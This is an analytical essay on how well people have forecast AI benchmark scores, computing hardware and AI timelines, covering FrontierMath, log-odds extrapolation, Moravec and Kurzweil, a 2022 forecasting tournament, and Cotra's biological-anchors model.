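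Tier 4 was an attempt to stay ahead of the models. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. At launch, AI had solved three of the 50 problems across all runs, and those solutions depended on assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

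Most of the rise in Tier 4 scores came late. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, followed by Astra at 97.6%. Someone who saw only the first two scores after launch could easily have expected the test to last for years.

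*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* said that if trends continued, larger models would not be enough and researchers would need better algorithms. This was more accurate than the speed of progress suggests, since Minerva's jump to 50% did depend on more than size, including extra training on 26 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical material. But the paper did not anticipate how soon someone would find the improvements.

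The two most recent saturated tests lasted 22 and 14 months, less time than MMLU or MATH. This suggests that tests are being exhausted faster, but both belong to one series in one subject. People also pay more attention to tests that AI has beaten, so a list like this one makes the average benchmark seem to be exhausted faster than it is.

After AI systems saturate a test, harder problems remain in the same subject. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Of the five systems tested, Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the others solved none. A forecaster predicting when this score will reach 50% has almost as little evidence as Steinhardt's forecasters had in 2021.

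### Why scores are hard to extrapolate

A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so a steady rise in percentage points must eventually stop. Growth is often slow at first as well, because most of the problems are too hard for current systems. It speeds up as the systems become able to solve problems of average difficulty, then slows again when only the hardest ones remain. The resulting curve is S-shaped, and the simplest version of it, the logistic curve, becomes a straight line when the score p is converted to log-odds:

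log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, because right and wrong answers are equally common. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 94% has log-odds of 2.75.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on whether the trend is extended in percentage points or in log-odds. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in the roughly 14 months between November 2024 and the end of 2025. That is about 2.8 percentage points a month, and another eight months at that rate gives 63%. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.38, or 0.25 a month. Another eight months at that rate gives 1.63, or 84%. The actual score by September 2026 was 94%, so extrapolating in log-odds instead of percentage points would have removed about two thirds of the error.

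But the answer depends a lot on the starting point. Log-odds rose by only 0.78 in the year after December 2024, when OpenAI reported 24% for o3, up from 2% a month earlier. A forecaster who starts from the 24% and extends that slower rate for eight more months gets 54%, a worse forecast than the straight line in percentage points from the earlier start. Using log-odds accounts for the ceiling on scores, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether a sudden jump is part of the trend.

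Log-odds also help explain the miss on Cybench. The median forecast was a rise from 35% to 62%, which adds 1.11 to the log-odds. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of the correct starting score, 45%, gives 71%. If respondents were thinking about improvement from the starting score, AI Digest's outdated figure of 35% accounts for about 9 points of the 20-point miss.

Scores on new tests are particularly hard to extrapolate because the tests are designed to defeat current systems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that when Tier 4 appeared, the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored 0%. The best model had solved only three of 48 problems, so its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly lie between about 1% and 17%. In log-odds, that range is more than twice as wide as for a model that solves 24 of the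 48. A score of zero has no log-odds, so most leading models' scores at launch could not be plotted on that scale. Someone forecasting scores on a new benchmark often has only one data point, compared with the five Moore had when he drew his line in 1965.

Researchers can learn more from a hard test by running it many times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best score in a single run of the first three tiers was 29%, while GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and all the models together had solved 57%. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems, so Epoch AI estimated that those models would solve no more than about 70% however many times they were run. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, its successors can probably learn to solve it reliably, so the share of problems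 solved at least once is an early sign of where single-run scores may go next. It made Epoch AI's separate projection of 70% in the first half of 2026 seem plausible. It is little help in forecasting scores above 70%, because the remaining problems need abilities that no existing model has shown.

Faulty problems can lower the highest score that a system can reach by answering correctly. Suppose that a fifth of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. A system that answers every problem correctly will then score only 80%. A system that scores 75% appears to have 25 points left to gain but has only 5, so its score will soon stop rising even if its ability continues to improve.

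FrontierMath contained far more errors than its makers believed. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious figure. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

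If all of those errors had made a correct answer count as wrong, no model could legitimately have scored above 58%. Many were probably less serious, but some problems that seemed out of reach in October 2025 may have been unsolvable as written, and part of the rise from 40.7% to 94% may reflect the repairs. A forecaster in 2025 would have had to predict corrections to the test as well as improvements in the models.

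Scores can also be too high if a model has trained on the test. A model that can solve half of the problems, and has memorized the answers to a fifth of them, will score about 60%. Test makers can check for this by keeping some problems secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI has access to and 42% of those held back. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-back problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the model had learned the answers, though samples this small could miss a modest effect.

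Even an honest score on sound problems depends on how the testers run the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the test also recorded 99.9% using software specific to OpenAI, but the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. A forecast of 65% would be about 2 points too high by one measure and 35 points too low by the other. A useful forecasting question must therefore specify the software, the number of attempts and the version of the test.

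### Who came closest

Among the forecasters Todd scored in October 2026, the heads of AI companies were the most accurate, and they were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Most other members expected less. AI passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

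AI Digest's respondents had forecast scores on the same mathematics test much more accurately, with less information. By January 2025 their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, higher than the figure Todd chose seven months later for the end of 2026. Both surveys attracted people who follow AI closely, so knowledge of the field is unlikely to explain the whole difference. AI Digest's group had a shorter deadline and had just seen o3 score twelve times the previous record.

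Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds these steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will tend to expect too little from a system that has just doubled a very low score. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, after which the forecasts became more accurate.

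Forecasters did worse still on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

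Some forecasts were too early. In April 2025 a scenario called *AI 2027* described a very rapid rise in AI abilities over the following years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months, an error of −4 months. This error is much smaller than that of Todd's FrontierMath forecast, which was three years too late. However, the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

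Todd's ranking covers only one period of fast progress, which favors forecasters who expected the most. For earlier forecasts, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress, not too little. Todd and most of the other forecasters, including people who underestimated test scores, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

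## People who forecast both hardware and AI

At Intel, the same people predicted transistor counts well and clock speeds badly, so a difference in skill could not explain the difference in accuracy. The gap in accuracy between hardware and AI forecasts can be tested the same way, by looking at people who made both. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both forecast how fast computers would become and used those forecasts to predict when AI would match people. In 2022 a large tournament asked the same participants to forecast chip prices, spending on AI and AI test scores.

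### Moravec's computers and robots

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations per second to match the human brain. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. He also thought that robots with human intelligence would be common by 2038.

Computers reached the forecast speed earlier than Moravec expected. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for about $5.2 million that ran at 10.3 trillion calculations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, a $499 games console released in 2020, has about the same peak speed, though in less precise arithmetic. Moravec's dates were therefore about six and ten years too late. It is too soon to judge the forecast about robots.

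Moravec raised the estimate for the brain tenfold in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He calculated that a program would need about 1 billion instructions per second to find edges and movement in images as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

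NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of 2025 performs about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second and had a list price of $1,999, so the forecast was right if each calculation counts as an instruction. A conventional processor is still far behind. Even with 24 cores, each running at 5.7 billion cycles per second and completing five instructions per cycle, it would execute less than 1 trillion instructions per second.

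Moravec derived his AI forecasts from his hardware forecasts by assuming that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. In a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he predicted that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with minds similar in many ways to a lizard's. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

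By 2010, computers were as fast as Moravec had forecast, but robots lacked the ability he expected to come with that speed. He estimated that a lizard's brain was equivalent to a few billion instructions per second, and Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010 could run several times that many. The robots on sale that year were mostly small machines that vacuumed floors, and no person-sized robot did the whole list of chores.

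### Kurzweil's computers and conversations

Kurzweil made more specific forecasts about how much calculation a fixed sum would buy. The table lists four hardware forecasts and three AI forecasts from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with speeds in trillions of calculations per second.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A $1,000 computer reaches 1 in 2009 | A $199 graphics card reached 1 in 2008, but ordinary processors were at about a tenth of that |
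| 1999 | A $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) reaches 20,000 in 2019 | About 54 |
| 2005 | Supercomputers reach 10,000 early in the 2010s | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| 2005 | A $1,000 computer reaches 10,000 around 2020 | About 20 to 40 |
| 1999 | In 2019 people mostly use computers through speech and gestures | Mostly keyboards and touchscreens |
| 1999 | By 2019 people begin to have relationships with automated companions | Companion chatbots were available by 2017 |
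| 1999, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | A chatbot passed a five-minute version in 2025 |

The 2019 price forecast was one of the worst hardware forecasts of its time. The figure of 54 trillion calculations per second is for a machine with four NVIDIA gaming cards at $1,199 each and a total price of about $6,000, equivalent to $4,000 in 1999. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) used an Apple iMac Pro, which performs 11 trillion, and found an even larger gap. The four-card machine fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 370, or 8.5 doublings. That is 15 to 22 years of progress at the growth rates that Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for AI chips. Counting the less precise 16-bit calculations that AI programs use would reduce the error to about nine years.

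Between Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019, the speed that $1,000 buys rises 5,000-fold, which requires a doubling every ten months, so he was not simply extending a past rate of growth. Starting from his 2009 figure and doubling it every two years would have given 128 trillion calculations per second for $4,000 in 2019, only 2.4 times too high.

Kurzweil forecast the much faster rate because he believed that exponential growth itself speeds up. Luu criticizes Kurzweil's curve for including a data point from before silicon chips, when progress followed a different trend. When Kurzweil made his forecast, chip makers were also racing to beat the industry's roadmap, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Luu recalls that engineers expected this to end soon, and that even undergraduate courses covered why smaller transistors would stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

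Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was right partly because buyers spent more. The K computer cost more than a billion dollars, so its speed is weak evidence of how much computing power $1,000 could buy.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it tries to pass as human in written conversation. Surprisingly, that date already looks much better than the hardware price forecasts that were supposed to support it. He expected cheap hardware to match the brain first, and researchers to learn how to write the software by studying the brain in detail. Cheap hardware fell far behind his schedule, and chatbots learned mainly from text. Yet in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the chatbot as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet on the 2029 date requires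 two-hour interviews, so a strict grader could still wait for a longer test before counting the prediction as correct.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were more accurate than his robot forecasts, but Kurzweil's most famous AI forecast was more accurate than his forecasts of how much computing power $1,000 would buy. With so few forecasts that can be graded, either result could be luck.

### How graders disagreed about Kurzweil

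Armstrong assessed many more of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split them into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers a list in random order. The volunteers rated as many as they could on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. About 30% were rated true, but with the "weakly" true and false ratings included, the predictions were about evenly divided between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was pretty good for predictions ten years ahead.

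The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 predictions, with 24 volunteers rating the whole list. They rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. This fits the general finding that forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made. The 2019 list also described a world with the very cheap computing that never arrived, and the two explanations could both be true.

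Kurzweil graded himself far higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009, or 82%, as "entirely correct". Part of the disagreement comes from how graders divide the text. If a prediction has four parts and three come true, a grader who splits it records three successes and one failure, while a grader who requires every part to be right records one failure. One reader who used the stricter rule put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%, and thought it would have been higher if each sentence had been graded separately.

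Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* also pointed out that a statement such as "computers are embedded in furniture" might mean always, usually, sometimes or at least once. Kurzweil's forecast about gestures has the same problem, because a generous grader could count swiping a touchscreen as a gesture. Misunderstandings probably lower the score overall. Another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that if a grader mistakes a prediction for a different claim about the future, that claim is more likely to be false than true.

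Graders can disagree even about a hardware forecast that gives a number. Kurzweil's forecast of 1 trillion calculations per second for 2009 was right for a cheap graphics card but about ten times too high for the main processor in the same computer. A grader can still report how far off it was in each case, which isn't possible for the statement about gestures because it has no number.

These totals can't show whether Kurzweil predicted hardware better than AI, because they combine predictions about computers with predictions about many other subjects. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) lists education, disabilities and communication among those subjects on its contents page.

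### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids most of these problems because its organizers chose the questions and wording in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

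Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined teams that mixed the two. Finally, they read the arguments of another team. For most quantities they gave five figures, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of being too high to one they thought had a 95% chance of being too high. The organizers paid for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For distant events, they also rewarded participants who correctly predicted what others would say, because outcomes as late as 2100 would not be known in time to pay for accuracy.

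Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument changed few minds. The experts were also not typical of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts who signed up had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

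#### AI questions

Four questions about AI have resolved. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with passages of several thousand words), and the fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
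|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. The four results are not fully independent. Better language models raised all the scores, so someone who misjudged those models in 2022 would probably have got all four questions wrong.

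On the gold medal question, the median superforecaster's forecast was 2035, about ten years too late, and the median domain expert's was 2030, about five years too late.

#### Price and spending questions

The participants also forecast the lowest price of one billion FLOPS on a widely used processor and the compute cost of the largest AI experiment. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converted the price forecasts into compute per dollar, so a higher number means cheaper compute. The low and high columns show the medians of the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentile forecasts.

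| Quantity by the end of 2024 | Low | Median | High | Best estimate of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | At least 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million | At least about $190 million |

The price estimate comes from Epoch AI's figure for the best GPU available in 2023. That figure was already six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and almost three times their high figure. For a technology as steady as transistors, the typical two-year error under the random-walk model is only about a factor of 1.4.

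A sixfold gap is 2.6 doublings. That is more than four years of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, and almost eight at the slower rate Epoch AI had measured in earlier data. The median forecast for 2024 therefore matched hardware that people could have bought years before the tournament.

Some of the gap may come from the conversion, since total compute per dollar also depends on how long a chip lasts and how much of its peak speed a program uses. But the teams' notes suggest a simpler explanation. The question referred participants to a Wikipedia article with old prices, and many started from those. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. Another participant observed that some people were predicting future prices worse than those already available. AI Digest later made the same kind of mistake in its survey, which gave an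 out-of-date starting score for Cybench.

The spending forecast was too low by a factor of at least five. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost OpenAI about $50 million, so the most expensive training run had probably exceeded the superforecasters' median for 2024 before they submitted it. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Google spent $191 million on compute for Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. Some training runs in 2024 may have cost more.

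Experts did only a little better, with a median of $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. They began with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate. Only five or six of the experts who answered the price and spending questions specialized in AI.

In October 2022, nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was costing. The cost of published training runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Several teams expected it to remain there, because technology companies were cutting costs and new research suggested that a shortage of text would keep models from growing much larger. Many participants started from the current cost and multiplied it by a modest number.

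The same caution led to far larger errors for later years. The superforecasters' median for the largest run by 2030 was $100 million, and their high figure was $250 million. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double only once every 8.4 years, which puts their 2050 median at about $300 million. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost passed the 2030 median seven years early and was almost two thirds of the 2050 median.

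A rough trend extrapolation would have done much better than the median forecast, even from the low starting figure of $10 million. The compute used in the largest training runs was then doubling about every six months. If that trend had continued and the compute a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years, spending would have grown a little more slowly than compute, rising about elevenfold to $110 million over the 26 months to the end of 2024. This is still too low, but by a factor less than half as large as the median forecast's. The forecasters had access to the growth figure, and some of them cited an older, even steeper trend but argued that it could not continue for long.

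The researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, based partly on that kind of growth. In August 2022, Cotra also forecast that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, slightly less than Epoch AI measured in 2023. This forecast assumed the discounts that large companies get, so it is not strictly comparable with the tournament's retail prices. But Cotra had corrected an earlier forecast that used an old chip, after a newer one turned out to offer two to three times as much computation per dollar. The tournament participants who used the Wikipedia figures did not make that correction, although they had the same information available.

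### What the tournament adds

For these forecasters, hardware was not clearly easier to predict than AI. Their price forecast was late by at least four years and their spending forecast by about two, while the experts' forecast for the Olympiad was late by five and the superforecasters' by ten. The hardware errors are large for quantities with a long record and a deadline only two years away. The Olympiad forecasts also extended much further ahead, so comparing the errors in years does not fairly measure how hard each question was.

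General pessimism about technology can't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

A better explanation is that hardware forecasts owe much of their accuracy to the method used. Moore and Intel's engineers worked from current measurements of what they were forecasting. The tournament's participants could have done the same, but many started from old prices and adjusted them by judgment. Kurzweil had good data but added an acceleration that the data barely supported. In both cases, extending a simple trend from an up-to-date starting point would have been more accurate. Forecasters of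 the Olympiad had no comparable series to extend.

The tournament's wider results support this explanation but don't prove it. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants were less accurate on these questions than both the no-change rule and trend extrapolation.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, where a standard deviation is the usual spread in accuracy between participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically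 significant. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Using a group median instead of a single forecaster mattered much more than using superforecasters instead of experts. But on the AI questions, experts gave the right outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, a difference that the overall scores don't show. The simple rules did well partly because some questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't show that trend extrapolation would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

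The participants' long-range forecasts were even less reliable. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. In the same survey, the median chance of growth that fast from any cause by 2100 was 3%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers thirty more years and all causes.

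Accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI, so it is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

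## Turning computing power into a date for AI

Moravec and Kurzweil based their AI forecasts on the brain's computing power. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) took the same approach in much more detail. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra narrowed the question to when a developer could afford enough compute to train a transformative model. In Epoch AI's summary, a transformative model is one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies were running.

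The forecast date for AI depends on how much compute it would take to train it with 2020 methods, and how fast the compute available to a developer would grow.

### The compute required

Cotra put the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times as much. Several of the estimates then use this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

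F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra's central estimate for P is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of rounds of practice needed to train that many parameters. Cotra set α at about 0.8, based on experience with existing models, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many rounds.

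H, the effective horizon length, is the length of each round in subjective seconds, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Learning to predict the next word takes almost no experience per round, but learning to master new skills over several months might take months. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Compute is proportional to H, so increasing H from a second to a year multiplies the compute required by about 30 million.

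Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other comparisons with biology. The table shows Epoch AI's summary of the central estimates and the weight Cotra gave each one.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Rounds last up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
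| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Rounds last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Rounds last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

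For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm that performs 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the lifetime anchor, the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because human designs are often less efficient than nature's.

Cotra also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had already used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. If so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

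The weights, added from the top of the table down, reach 50% halfway through the medium-horizon range, near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so the gap was nearly twelve orders of magnitude.

### From compute to years

Cotra assumed that after 2025 the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

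These assumptions multiply compute per dollar by 1.32 each year, spending by 1.41 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.22 to 1.41. Together they multiply effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, by 2.3 to 2.6 a year. The waiting time is then:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still to cover ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.40). At that rate, covering twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which gives 2050, Cotra's median date. In the full model, spending rises very fast before 2025 and slows once it reaches the limit, but the two effects roughly cancel.

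Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives Cotra's growth rate as 3.6 times a year, which would shorten the wait to 22 years. This is probably a mistake, because it equals Alexander's figure for the actual growth of physical compute alone and fits neither Cotra's doubling times nor the 2050 median. Alexander puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7 times a year, based on Epoch AI's data. At that rate, the wait is about 12 years and the date is 2032.

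All these dates depend on the threshold being right. The next table shows how long the wait would be if the threshold were three orders of magnitude lower or higher.

| Growth in effective compute per year | 9 orders of magnitude | 12 orders of magnitude | 15 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 23 years | 30 years | 38 years |
| 3.6 times | 16 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 10.7 times | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |

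A thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by seven or eight years at Cotra's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, but by only three at the fastest rate of 10.7 times a year. The lifetime and evolution anchors, however, differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which is 33 years of growth at Cotra's rate and 13 years at the fastest.

The date is just as sensitive to assumptions about growth in spending and price-performance. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the tournament superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model, the date moved to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected both to grow slowly.

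### How the inputs turned out

It is too early to score the 2050 date, but we can compare Cotra's inputs with later data. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which examined Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, published in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, Davidson set the threshold the same way as Cotra but added a feedback loop in which AI systems gradually take over AI research tasks, speeding up further progress. By Alexander's account, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

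Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and price-performance but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%, or a threefold gain.

Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looks accurate. If physical compute grew 3.6 times a year and price-performance grew 1.49 times, the cost of the largest run grew about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the estimated $191 million that Google spent on Gemini Ultra in 2023 would grow to about $1.1 billion in 2025.

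But Cotra expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace instead, that error will matter almost as much as the one in algorithmic progress. The next table shows the effect of correcting each error separately, with the threshold kept at twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth rate corrected | Effective compute per year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
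| Neither | 2.5 times | 30 years | 2050 |
| Physical compute | 4.7 times | 18 years | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress | 5.8 times | 16 years | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |

Cotra's forecast of price-performance had a reasonable growth rate but a poor starting point. The revised figure from 2022, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, was nearly ten times the original figure. Cotra switched to a newer chip, assumed that large companies would pay a half to a third of the rental prices in the first forecast, and assumed that programs would use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. If the newer chip and the discounts each account for a factor of 2.5, the total is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4.

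A tenfold error moves the date by only two and a half years at Cotra's original growth rate, but Cotra's median moved by ten years in the same revision, from 2050 to 2040. The most important reason was that Cotra lowered the threshold. Cotra first imagined a model that could do almost any remote job, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth alone moved the date for automating the whole economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³², after judging that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox thought any estimate from 1% to 10% was defensible, so this change rests on much weaker evidence than the growth rates do.

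### Measuring algorithmic progress

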